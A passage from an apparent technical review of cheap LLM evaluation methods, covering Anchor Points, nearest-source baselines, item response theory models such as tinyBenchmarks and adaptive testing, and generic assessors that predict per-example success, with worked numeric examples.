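| Falcon-7B | SST-2 | 0.09 | 92% |
| deberta-v3-base | QQP | 0.11 | 89% |
| text-davinci-003 | QQP | 0.16 | 76% |
| text-curie-001 | QQP | 0.30 | 54% |

The paper lists deberta-v3-base's accuracy on QQP as 85%, so a rule that marks every answer as right would have about 85% agreement, 4 points less than the anchors achieved. If the anchor estimates also marked 85 of every 100 answers as right, 89% agreement means they identified between nine and ten of the 15 failures per 100 answers, while the constant rule identifies none. For text-curie-001, an older OpenAI model, the estimates were hardly better than coin flips. Its successes and failures were scattered across the Anchor Point Map instead of forming regions.

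### Ten random sources and 77 targets

A single case can turn out well or badly by chance, so Vivek and colleagues also ran a systematic test. They drew 10 of the 87 pairs at random as sources, estimated the class that each of the other 77 chose on every example, and repeated this 100 times for each of the six GLUE tasks. The table shows how often, on average, the estimated class matched the actual choice on individual examples. "Nearest source" is a baseline that copies the answers of the source most similar to the target.

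| Task | Random source | Source average | Nearest source, 10 random examples | Nearest source, all examples | 10 anchors | 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| QQP | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RTE | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| QNLI | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| MRPC | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
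| MNLI | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The source average, which uses none of the target's answers, is wrong about the target's choice on 40% of examples. Using the target's answers on ten anchors halves that to 20%, though this comparison doesn't show whether those answers have to come from carefully chosen examples.

### Copying the nearest source

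In the nearest-source baseline, an evaluator runs the target on a few random examples and, for each source, adds up the absolute differences between the source's confidences and the target's. If the target's confidences on three examples are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, a source with 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 is at a distance of 0.3, and one with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 is at a distance of 0.9. The evaluator then copies the closest source's recorded predictions for the rest of the benchmark, without needing correlations, clusters or fitted lines.

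With ten random examples, this simple procedure reached 0.79, against 0.80 for ten anchors. The difference is within the noise. Vivek and colleagues put the standard error of each task's figure at a tenth of its standard deviation, so the standard error of the gap between the two averages is about 0.01. Just finding out which earlier model the target resembles therefore gives 19 of the 20 points that ten anchors gain over the source average.

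Ten examples are enough to find the closest source because the sources differ so much from one another. Comparing the target with every source on the entire benchmark raised agreement only from 0.79 to 0.81. The baseline is limited because there may be no close match among the ten sources. Fitted lines can avoid this limit because they can produce a pattern of confidences that no single source has. With 100 anchors, they did better than the full-benchmark comparison on RTE, MRPC and MNLI.

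More sources make a close match likelier, and the baseline then overtakes the anchors. These are the average agreements when both methods use ten examples from the target:

| | 5 sources | 10 sources | 30 sources | 50 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest source | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Anchors | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In this study, a source that closely matches the target could be the same model with another prompt. For a generative target, the chance that the sources include such a match is 22% with ten random sources and 83% with 50. An evaluator testing a new model would have no such source, so the baseline's lead with 50 sources may not hold for a new model.

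TailoredBench, a 2025 method, builds on the nearest-source idea. It runs the target on a small shared set of examples to find similar earlier models, then uses those models to choose further examples for the target and to predict its results on the ones it skips. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation.

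### Models that give one answer to everything

The accuracies of the 27 BERT-type models suggest that a few answers may predict the rest partly because many of these models failed to learn the task and gave the same answer to every example. On QNLI, 13 of them score exactly 50.5%. On QQP, eight score exactly 63.9%. On RTE, five score 47.2% and three score 52.7%, which add up to almost exactly 100%, as one would expect if one group always answered "yes" and the other always "no". Vivek and colleagues did not tune the training of each model, because they wanted a wide range of performance.

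A model that always gives the same answer is very easy to predict. Suppose that half the sources always answer "yes", half always answer "no", and the target always answers "yes". Copying a random source gives 50% agreement on average, but one answer from the target is enough to find a source that matches it on every example. The evaluator then knows that the target always answers "yes", but has learned nothing about which questions are hard for a model that can do the task.

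It is unclear how much of the 20-point gain comes from such cases, since the paper doesn't report agreement separately for targets that clearly beat chance. Collapsed models can't explain the whole gain, because QNLI has the lowest agreement for ten anchors even though almost half of its BERT-type models seem to have collapsed in this way. Still, an average over these 77 targets is a doubtful guide to how well anchors would predict a competent model's mistakes.

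### Outlying targets, and why more anchors hardly helped

Agreement also varied widely around these averages. With ten anchors, its standard deviation ranged from 0.12 on SST-2 to 0.20 on MNLI, and with 100 anchors from 0.11 to 0.20. On MNLI, where ten anchors averaged 0.79, one standard deviation below the average is 0.59. Vivek and colleagues attribute the spread to targets that don't follow the sources' trends, of which text-curie-001 is the clearest example. The nearest-source baseline varied even more on all six tasks, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.26 for ten examples. The anchors' smaller spread is a better argument for using them than their one-point lead in average agreement.

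An evaluator can't recognise an outlier from the estimates alone, but a small additional test would expose the worst ones. The evaluator could run the target on 20 more random examples and trust the estimates only if at least 16 match the target's answers. A target with a true agreement of 92% would pass about 98% of the time, while one with a true agreement of 54% would pass less than 2% of the time. The test is much less reliable for targets in between, which are more common.

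Going from 10 to 100 anchors raised average agreement by one point, again within the noise, and lowered it on QNLI and MNLI. One reason for the small gain is that the score matrices have low rank. If two or three patterns account for most of the differences between models, ten well-spread anchors are enough to estimate how strongly the target model follows each one.

The way the lines are fitted probably also limits agreement. However many anchors there are, each example depends on a single anchor and each line is fitted to ten points. Extra anchors give each example more candidates to be paired with, but with only ten sources, the highest correlation among 100 candidates may be due to chance. Using more sources makes the correlations more reliable, but agreement rose only to 0.82 with 50 sources. Adding anchors or sources also can't correct the estimates when the target doesn't follow the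 fitted lines.

### Which families of models predict each other

A line may fail for a target because the sources belong to a different kind of model. In an appendix, Vivek and colleagues tested this with four families: the fine-tuned BERT-type models, GPT-type models without instruction tuning, instruction-tuned GPT-type models, and OpenAI's models. For each family, they found pairs of examples whose confidences had a correlation above 0.8 within that family and fitted a line to each pair. They then measured how far the lines' predictions were from the confidences of models in another family, averaging over 1,000 pairs from each task.

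Most of the errors were low. They were lowest for lines fitted to a mixture of all the families. Lines fitted to BERT-type models alone gave poor estimates for the other families. This makes sense because only the BERT-type models had been trained on the tasks, so different examples can be hard for the two groups, as with the ambiguous SST-2 review.

On this basis Vivek and colleagues recommend taking sources from several families. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The test used only pairs of examples that correlated strongly among the sources, and many examples in a real benchmark don't correlate strongly with any other. The mixture of all the families included the target's own family, so its low errors don't show that a mixture would work for a target from a family outside it. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous theory for choosing sources.

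### Examples that stayed wrong

Some errors were due to the examples rather than the target model. When Vivek and colleagues compared the estimated and true maps for Falcon-7B on SST-2, they found a small group of reviews in the sparser regions that the anchors captured badly. Changing the random seed and the number of anchors didn't fix this. They mention the finding in the paper's ethics statement, where they warn that small evaluation sets can leave out minorities in the data, such as text in low-resource languages. They don't give the size of the group or its error rate.

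The rule for choosing anchors makes such a group likely, because K-medoids minimises a total distance to which a few isolated examples contribute little. For example, a review whose correlation with its nearest anchor is 0.1 is at a distance of 0.9. Making it an anchor lowers the total by 0.9, plus any reduction for its few neighbours. In a cluster of 100 reviews, replacing the anchor with one whose correlation with them is 0.02 higher on average lowers the total by 2. K-medoids will therefore tend to refine the large clusters first, and an isolated review may not become an anchor until the set of anchors is very large.

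The source models' records are enough to find most examples of this kind in advance, because these examples correlate weakly with every anchor. An evaluator who needs per-example estimates could run the target on them directly or mark their results as unknown. This is worth doing even when average agreement is high. If the estimates for 20 of 842 reviews are always wrong, agreement falls by less than 2.4 points, but those may be the reviews a developer is looking for.

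### Rankings, and a harder test on MMLU

Anchors also did better than random examples at ranking models on GLUE, a task that does not require an accurate estimate for any single example. The area under the curve of Kendall's rank correlation for 1 to 30 examples was 0.612 for the Anchor Point Weighted score, 0.571 for the predictor and 0.528 for random selection. Ignoring ties, these areas mean that the weighted score put about 81% of model pairs in the right order, the predictor 79% and random selection 76%.

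The weighted score had a small but consistent advantage. It beat random selection in 29 of the 30 combinations of task and model group, and it beat the predictor in 27. The model groups were each family separately and all the families together. The advantage shrank with larger sets. In 19 of the 30 combinations, random selection matched the weighted score before the sets reached 100 examples, and in five of those 19 it then overtook the weighted score.

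One experiment came close to the method's intended use, in which free models serve as sources for expensive ones. With ten open models as sources and OpenAI's models as targets, the weighted score reached 0.573, the predictor 0.543 and random selection 0.502. On QNLI, however, the predictor reached only 0.312, compared with 0.449 for random selection. The lines learned from open models evidently didn't fit the OpenAI models on that task.

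The predictor did worse again on the six MMLU subjects, where it had only seven source models to learn from. It averaged 0.336, compared with 0.378 for random selection, and beat random selection on only three subjects. The weighted score still averaged higher than both, at 0.445, which is consistent with its weaker assumption about the target.

Both anchor methods failed on Global Facts, where the predictor scored 0.052, the weighted score 0.151 and random selection 0.251. One of its questions is what percentage of American children aged 13 to 15 reported being bullied in 2015. A model that answers this correctly need not answer any other question correctly, so there may be little real correlation for an anchor to use. Chance correlations are also common with seven sources, and Vivek and colleagues expect more sources to help. The experiment measured only rankings, and the paper contains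 no figure for per-example agreement on MMLU or any other test of knowledge.

### No retest on recent models

All these agreement figures come from classification tasks with two or three classes, and from very old models. Those of known size had between 3 million and 7 billion parameters, and the most capable model tested was text-davinci-003. No one appears to have repeated the per-example test on models from 2025 or 2026, although later studies of full-benchmark scores found that estimates get worse when the target model is stronger than the source models.

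The neglect follows from the field's aim. Ling and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, define that aim as recovering full-benchmark scores and rankings, and they list Anchor Points as a method for those two purposes only. Bowyer and colleagues left the predictor out of their comparison because it gave worse full-benchmark scores than the weighted average of the anchors. That result doesn't show how accurate the predictor's estimates are on single examples.

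Even researchers whose methods predict single results tend to report averages. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions and fitted statistical models that give a probability of success for each question. But their main results are errors in a language model's average score on a task, which they consider easier to interpret and closer to how practitioners use benchmarks. They included anchor points only as a way of choosing questions, and with about 64 or more questions, anchor points did roughly as well as random selection.

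Two other papers from 2026 do report accuracy on single examples, but neither makes its predictions from only a few of the target model's answers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) predicts the results of 41 models on unseen questions and rightly computes AUC separately for each model. But it estimates each model's abilities from 90% of a benchmark's questions and predicts only the remaining 10%.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict which programming tasks a coding agent will solve. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, their predictions had an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that gives every agent the task's average solve rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal, their AUC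 was 0.923 and the baseline's was 0.839.

These numbers are impressive, but they are not evidence that the method can do what anchors are for, which is to find the particular tasks on which a new agent departs from the usual order of difficulty. The formula that Ge and colleagues use subtracts a task's difficulty from the agent's ability, so it ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, and that order is nearly the same as the order by average solve rate. Within one agent, the formula's AUC can therefore hardly differ from the baseline's. Almost all of the improvement must come from pooling the agents and telling the strong ones from the weak ones.

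## Latent-ability models, from 2024

Ability minus difficulty, the formula that Ge and colleagues applied to coding agents, is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT) and goes by the name of the Rasch model. It gives each language model one number, its ability θ, and each example one number, its difficulty b. The difference between them is the log-odds of a right answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

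When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, p, is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two more to 88%. Statisticians call ability latent because no one can observe it directly. An evaluator has to infer it from some answers and can then use it to predict others.

### Five answers and a sixth

The difficulties come from the source models' records. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut that sets an example's difficulty to ln((1 − r) / r), where r is the sources' average success rate on it. An example that 73% of the sources solve has a difficulty of −1, and one that 12% solve has a difficulty of 2. Zero on this scale is the sources' average ability.

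Suppose a target answers five anchors and gets the three easiest right:

| Difficulty | Target's answer | Chance of success if θ = 0 | Chance of success if θ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Right | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| −1 | Right | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0 | Right | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3 right | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. An ability of 0 is too low because it predicts 2.5 right answers, while 0.59 predicts the actual 3. The target's estimated log-odds of solving a sixth example with a difficulty of −0.5 are then 0.59 + 0.5 = 1.09, which is a probability of about 75%.

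Five answers leave this estimate uncertain. The standard error of the ability is about 1.1, and a shift of that size in either direction changes the prediction to 50% or 90%. The ability estimate depends only on how many answers were right. A target that failed the two easiest anchors and solved the three hardest would get the same 0.59, although that pattern ought to make an evaluator doubt the model. If all five answers were right, the most likely ability would be infinite. Most software avoids this by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare.

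Researchers applied IRT to language tasks well before 2024. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), cited in Takayama and Shimizu's *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), calibrated a scale of textual interpretation on people's answers and used it to compare language systems with a human population. Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) used IRT on leaderboards and, according to *tinyBenchmarks*, showed that it could reliably predict models' responses to examples they had not answered.

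### Discrimination, and more than one ability

The Rasch model ranks the examples in the same order for every target. The two-parameter model relaxes this by giving each example a discrimination a, which measures how sharply success on it depends on ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

A target with an ability of −1 has a 5% chance of correctly answering an example with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, and a 38% chance on an example with a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0. A target with an ability of 2 is more likely to get the first example right than the second, with chances of 95% and 73%. If an example has a discrimination of 0, as might happen with a mislabelled question, ability makes no difference.

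In this model, if language models' log-odds of answering one example correctly are plotted against their log-odds on another, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two examples' discriminations. Anchor Points depends on the same pattern, which is what one would expect if a single ability governed the whole benchmark. But IRT can work from right-or-wrong records, because fitting it never requires the log-odds of a 0 or a 1, which are infinite. It also combines all the anchors into one estimate of ability, whereas each line in Anchor Points uses a single anchor. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) represents the table of log-odds as a matrix of rank 2, so fitting the model is related to low-rank matrix completion.

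Giving each target only one ability is still a severe restriction, because two targets with the same ability get identical estimates on every example. A latent-ability model of this kind can't represent the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly equal coding scores but did well on different tasks.

*tinyBenchmarks*, by Maia Polo and colleagues, therefore gives each language model several abilities, θ₁ to θ_d, and gives each example a weight for each of them:

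ln(p / (1 − p)) = α₁θ₁ + … + α_dθ_d − β

The weights α show which abilities the example requires, and β makes it harder or easier for every model. Suppose an example has weights of 1 and 0 on two abilities and a β of 1. A target with abilities (2, 0) has log-odds of 1 and a 73% chance of success. A target with abilities (0, 2) has log-odds of −1 and a 27% chance. The two targets could still have the same score on a benchmark that draws equally on both abilities.

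### How *tinyBenchmarks* fits the model

For MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues took 395 language models' right-or-wrong records from a public leaderboard and used three-quarters of the models as sources. They fitted the sources' abilities and the examples' parameters together by variational inference, a fast method for approximating the plausible range of each unknown, and used the middle of each range as the estimate. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and chose the number that gave the best predictions for source models they had set aside.

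To evaluate a target, these methods freeze the examples' parameters and run the target on the anchors. Only the target's abilities are then unknown, and an ordinary logistic regression estimates them. Each anchor is one data point, with its weights α as the predictors, its β as a fixed offset, and whether the target answered correctly as the outcome. Putting the fitted abilities into the formula gives the probability that the target would answer each remaining example correctly.

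With 15 abilities, each example has 16 parameters, which the fit has to learn from about 300 right-or-wrong marks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, object that 395 models are too few for so many abilities. On a standard measure of misfit, for which values up to 0.08 are acceptable, they got values between 364 and 647 for the released parameters. The misfit may be partly due to the software. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the py-irt package, which also uses variational inference, recovered the true parameters much less accurately than other methods. Another standard package failed to converge on four of six large benchmarks.

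### Two ways of choosing the anchors

*tinyBenchmarks* compares two kinds of clustering. The first represents each example as a list of ones and zeros showing which sources answered it correctly. K-means groups similar lists, and the example nearest the centre of each group becomes an anchor, weighted by the group's size as in Anchor Points. Ideally, a model gets the anchor right if and only if it gets the rest of the group right.

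These lists have as many entries as there are sources, and two of them can match by accident or because of patterns that don't hold for newer models. The second approach therefore uses K-means to group the examples by their fitted parameters, at most 16 numbers per example. Examples in the same group are about equally hard and require similar abilities. Maia Polo and colleagues tested both approaches on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Estimates of these models' MMLU scores became clearly worse with anchors from the right-or-wrong records, but only slightly worse with anchors from the IRT parameters, so the released versions of the benchmarks use the IRT anchors.

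### From probabilities to a full-benchmark score

The p-IRT (performance-IRT) estimator adds the target's actual results on the anchors to the predicted probabilities that it answers each of the other examples correctly, then divides by the total number of examples. With 100 anchors and 14,000 questions, predictions make up more than 99% of the estimate. The estimate is therefore wrong whenever those probabilities are too high or too low on average, and adding anchors doesn't correct an IRT model that has the wrong form.

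The weighted average of the anchor results has the opposite weakness. It doesn't depend on the IRT model, but it is noisy when there are few anchors. The generalised estimator, gp-IRT, mixes the two:

estimate = λ · (weighted anchor average) + (1 − λ) · (p-IRT estimate)

λ = B² / (V/m + B²)

Here m is the number of anchors, V is the variance of single results, and B is the typical error of IRT predictions of the score. If B is 3 points, V is 0.2 and there are 100 randomly chosen anchors, then λ = 0.0009 / (0.002 + 0.0009) = 0.31, so p-IRT gets 69% of the weight. For clustered anchors, which are less noisy, *tinyBenchmarks* divides V by 4, and λ rises to 0.64. With that λ, a weighted anchor average of 72% and a p-IRT estimate of 68% give a combined estimate of 70.6%.

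With 100 anchors, this method estimated the MMLU scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 points. For comparison, if a target's true score is 70%, its score on 100 random examples is off by about 3.7 points on average. Among 99 randomly selected targets, the error exceeded 4 points for only one, a model with an extremely low score. Maia Polo and colleagues also reached errors of about 2 points on three other benchmarks, using 100 examples from each component dataset.

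All these errors are errors in averages. The mixing step in gp-IRT can't improve the estimates for single examples, because it adjusts the average and leaves every probability unchanged. The procedure for finding B is very close to a per-example test, though. Maia Polo and colleagues fit the abilities of held-out source models on half the examples and predict the models' results on the other half. But they average the predictions and the results for each model before comparing them, so errors on different examples can cancel.

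*tinyBenchmarks* also handles partial credit in a way that suits averages better than single examples. It converts scores between 0 and 1 to right or wrong using a cutoff, chosen to keep the overall average about the same. This hardly affects the full-benchmark score, but an estimate for a single example can no longer distinguish a score of 0.6 from a perfect one if both are above the cutoff. Bowyer and colleagues later treated estimating the full-benchmark score as a plain regression problem, without modelling latent abilities.

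### Choosing the next example adaptively

Some answers reveal more about ability than others. If a target has a 99% chance of solving an example, a right answer is hardly news. Statisticians measure how much an answer is expected to reveal by its Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model is

I = a² · p(1 − p)

With a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90%, and 0.01 when p is 99%. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. The standard error of the ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. An evaluator therefore needs at least 45 examples of discrimination 1 to reduce the standard error to 0.3, and at least 400 to reduce it to 0.1. With a discrimination of 2, these minimums fall to 12 and 100.

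An adaptive test uses this formula to pick each example based on the previous answers. The ATLAS system of Li and colleagues starts every target's ability estimate at 0 and gives it an example of about that difficulty. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next example at random from the five unused ones with the most information at that ability. It stops once the standard error falls below a threshold, but always gives at least 30 examples and at most 500. Its latent-ability model has a third parameter for each example, the chance that a weak language model gets it right by guessing or for some other unintended reason.

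Li and colleagues calibrated this model on more than 3,000 language models per benchmark and tested it on several hundred others. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated full-benchmark score across the test models, in percentage points, with the number of examples each test model answered in brackets.

| Method | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 4.9 (100) | 2.1 (100) | 2.4 (100) |
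| *tinyBenchmarks* | 5.0 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.9 (97) |
| metabench | 5.4 (133) | 1.7 (154) | 5.0 (93) |
| ATLAS, strictest threshold | 4.8 (70) | 2.3 (48) | 2.0 (41) |

The main benefit of choosing examples adaptively is that fewer are needed. With only 41 to 70 examples, the errors are close to those from 100 random ones. *tinyBenchmarks* gets good results on HellaSwag even though its latent-ability model fits that benchmark extremely poorly, which again shows that an accurate average is little evidence of a good model fit.

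The metabench method (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed selection of examples. According to Takayama and Shimizu, its developers fitted IRT models to the records of more than 5,000 language models and kept the most informative examples from six benchmarks. In the table, metabench is the best method on TruthfulQA and the worst on the other two benchmarks. A second version of the selection, with 58 HellaSwag examples, had an error of 11.5 points on HellaSwag.

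An adaptive test stops once the standard error of its ability estimate is small enough, but that standard error can understate the actual error. At a standard error of 0.1, the estimate should differ from the whole-benchmark estimate by about 0.08 on average. It differed by 0.06 on TruthfulQA but by about 0.16 on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. A few extreme targets may explain part of the excess. Selecting the most informative examples also likely contributes, because it tends to pick examples whose discrimination the fit has overestimated.

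Li and colleagues also removed many examples before the test began: those that more than 95% of the models solved, those on which the models' results hardly varied, and those whose results had a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. Removing them makes sense for measuring ability, but someone who wants an estimate for every example still needs estimates for the removed ones, and general ability is least useful for predicting results in the last group.

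Adaptive testing can also be used only to rank models. Balkır and colleagues rank four models at a time on tasks with graded outputs, such as summaries and translations, and stop testing a model once its place is clear. Using about 2% of the examples, their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the true ones, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random examples. A fixed set of the most discriminating examples reached 0.71.

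### Are answers independent once ability is known?

All these models assume local independence, which *AI Cartography* (2026) defines to mean that, given the abilities, the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Success on one example can therefore raise the estimate for another only by raising the estimate of ability. Two questions about the same passage would probably violate this assumption, since a language model that misreads the passage may get both wrong regardless of its ability.

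One test of the independence assumption subtracts the predicted probability from each actual result, then correlates these differences across language models for every pair of examples. If the assumption holds, the correlations should be near zero. Li and colleagues found averages between 0.002 and 0.011. They conclude that independence holds reasonably well and suggest that shared templates or topics explain the few stronger correlations.

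Even very small correlations matter when there are many anchors. If every pair of anchors has the same leftover correlation ρ and all anchors are equally informative, m anchors determine the ability only as well as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many anchors there are. The last two columns below apply the formula to the measured averages, so they are rough.

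| Benchmark | Average leftover correlation | Pairs above 0.2 | Worth of 100 anchors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 83 | 500 |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 72 | 250 |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 59 | 143 |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 48 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 48 | 91 |

On ARC and TruthfulQA, about half the value of 100 anchors disappears in this way.

Extra anchors eventually add little to predictions for single examples, even if the answers are independent. Take an example with a discrimination of 1 on which the target's true chance is near 50%. Roughly 350 more anchors would reduce the standard error of the ability from 0.3 to 0.1, and the typical error in the predicted probability from about 7.5 points to 2.5. The outcome would still be close to a coin flip, however many anchors were used. This may be another reason agreement hardly rose when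 Vivek and colleagues went from 10 anchors to 100.

Correlations between examples that the ability doesn't explain could in principle improve the estimates. With few anchors, though, these leftover correlations offer little gain. On HellaSwag, an example has a leftover correlation above 0.2 with about 1% of the others, so only about one of 100 random anchors would be correlated with it at that level, and a correlation that weak would add little.

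#### Where one ability fits badly

The average correlations can also hide differences between subjects. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate one-ability model to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using records of about 6,500 language models. In high school psychology, the strongest pattern accounted for 64% of the variation between language models and was almost 13 times as strong as the next. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as strong as the next. A single ability may therefore be nearly enough to describe how language models perform in high school psychology, but it describes their performance in abstract algebra poorly.

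Across all subjects, 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (26%) had a fitted discrimination of zero, including 45% of those in high school mathematics and 43% in professional law. For each of these questions, the fitted model predicts the same probability of a correct answer for every target, however well the target did on the anchors. Takayama and Shimizu don't allow negative discriminations, so some of these may be questions on which better models did worse. Others may have been too hard for nearly all of the models in these older records, and might discriminate between stronger sources.

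Predicting from a single ability can even get a language model's overall score wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, two language models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on hard examples and the other on easy ones. In the latent-ability model they used, a higher ability implies a higher chance of success on every example, so the predicted probabilities can't match both scores. Li and colleagues regard it as an advantage of abilities over scores that they distinguish these two language models.

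### Tests on single examples

Direct tests of per-example predictions start from many more answers than an evaluator would want to collect. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) combines right-or-wrong results with the length of a model's written reasoning. The paper tests this method on 28 target models and 100 competition mathematics questions, estimating each target's abilities from 80 questions and predicting its results on the other 20. It scores the predictions by mean absolute error, which rewards rounding a forecast to 0 or 1.

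*Beyond Scores*, from April 2026, reports the more detailed test. It divides mathematical skill into 35 abilities, such as algebra, geometry and multi-step problem solving. A language model labels each question with the abilities it requires, and experts check a tenth of the labels. A small neural network estimates each tested model's 35 abilities from that model's results. As in ordinary IRT, raising an ability can only raise the predicted chance of a correct answer.

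The test randomly split each of three mathematics benchmarks ten times, using 90% of the questions for fitting and 10% for prediction. On each benchmark, the AUC, calculated separately for each model, averaged above 0.81 across the 41 models. When abilities estimated on one benchmark were used to predict results on another, the mean AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.81. Within physics, chemistry and computer science, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79.

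These results do measure per-example prediction, but they provide little evidence about estimates from a few anchors. On MATH500, for instance, the test uses 450 questions, 90% of the benchmark, to predict results on the other 50.

The bigger problem is that none of the three baselines can distinguish between held-out questions. *Beyond Scores* treats these questions as completely new and gives them all the same neutral difficulty, so an IRT model with one ability must predict the same probability for each, and its AUC is 0.5 by construction. The second baseline also has an AUC of 0.5, because it uses the target's overall accuracy for every question, and the third is random guessing. Beating all three shows that the ability labels carry some information about which questions a model will solve, but not that the 35 estimated abilities capture anything particular to that model.

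In a score matrix, the source models have already answered the held-out questions, so each question's difficulty is known, and even rough knowledge of difficulty gives a high AUC. Suppose a target solves 90% of the easier half of a benchmark and 30% of the harder half. A rule that uses only which half each question belongs to has an AUC of 0.81, about the same as the average for *Beyond Scores*. The labels may give similar information by marking kinds of questions that are hard for most models. A fair test for filling a score matrix would use the other 40 models' average result on each question as a baseline. The neutral difficulties are, however, suited to predicting results on new questions that no model has answered.

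### Records of probabilities instead of marks

Several methods from 2026 extend IRT from right-or-wrong marks to probabilities and other graded results. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) fits either the probability a model gives to the correct choice or its success rate over repeated attempts, and finds that reliable calibration then takes far fewer source models. On a typical task, the graded scores that Balkır and colleagues studied had about a tenth of the variance of right-or-wrong marks with the same average, so one graded score gives about as much information about ability as ten marks.

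Takayama and Shimizu fit probabilities and marks together, so some models can have probabilities and others marks. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with marks improved the estimates of the examples' parameters slightly more than adding 100 more models with marks. But adding models with marks to a set that had only probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives marks the same weight as probabilities even though marks are noisier.

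Both probabilities and marks were available on MMLU for 22 language models. The typical standard error of a model's ability in a subject was 0.126 from probabilities and 0.502 from marks. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so using probabilities reduced it as much as answering 16 times as many questions would. A few subjects with very large errors inflate that figure. In professional law, the largest subject, using probabilities was equivalent to answering about seven times as many questions.

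Probabilities would mainly help per-example estimates by giving the same ability and example parameters from fewer anchors and fewer sources. They don't give a one-ability model the flexibility it lacks in abstract algebra. With probabilities, the model also predicts how much probability the target assigns to the correct answer, rather than whether the target will be right. The marks of the 22 models tended to produce higher abilities than their probabilities did, and much of the difference in average results went away when Takayama and Shimizu counted each model's most probable option as its answer. An evaluator who calibrated the examples on open models' probabilities and then tested a closed model by its marks would therefore tend to overestimate the closed model.

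When a model reasons before answering, its probability of choosing the correct option can't be read directly from its next-word probabilities. The closest substitute is its success rate over repeated runs, which also works for closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

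## Predictors that also read the example, from 2024

Ability models and the fitted lines of Anchor Points can estimate a target's result on an example only if source models have already answered it, because they get the example's difficulty or its correlation with an anchor from those answers. This is a problem when developers add new questions to a benchmark, or when a company wants to know whether a model will correctly answer a customer's question and nobody has worked out the right answer yet.

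An assessor is a separate classifier that can use the text of a new example to predict whether a given model will succeed on it. Earlier researchers trained a new assessor for each language model. In 2022, Lexin Zhou and colleagues used this approach to catch almost half of the failures of much larger models without running those models. But each assessor has to learn from thousands of its model's own results, which aren't available for a target model that has answered only a few examples. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) set out to remove this requirement in *100 instances is all you need*.

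### The generic assessor

Their generic assessor is one classifier for all language models. Its input has two parts. The first, g(m), is the list of model m's right-or-wrong results on about 100 reference examples, which play the role of anchors. The second, f(x), is a list of numbers that describes the text of example x. The output h(g(m), f(x)) is the estimated probability that m answers x correctly. Training looks for the classifier h that minimises

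Σₘ Σₓ ℓ( h(g(m), f(x)), z(m, x) )

where m runs over the source models, x runs over the training examples, and z(m, x) is 1 if m answered x correctly and 0 if it did not. The loss ℓ is large when the probability is far from the outcome. In logistic regression, one of the classifiers they tried, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.9 then costs 0.11 if the model succeeds and 2.30 if it fails.

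Each pair of a source model and a training example is one data point. In the larger of the two experiments, eight source models and 21,016 training examples give about 168,000 pairs, but these contain only eight different lists of reference results, one for each source model. The classifier therefore has only eight models to compare when it learns how a model's answers to the reference examples should change the estimates of its other results.

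To use the assessor, an evaluator runs the target on the references, then gives the classifier those results and the text of any new example. The evaluator doesn't need the correct answer to the new example or a source model's answer to it.

### Comparing the new text with the references

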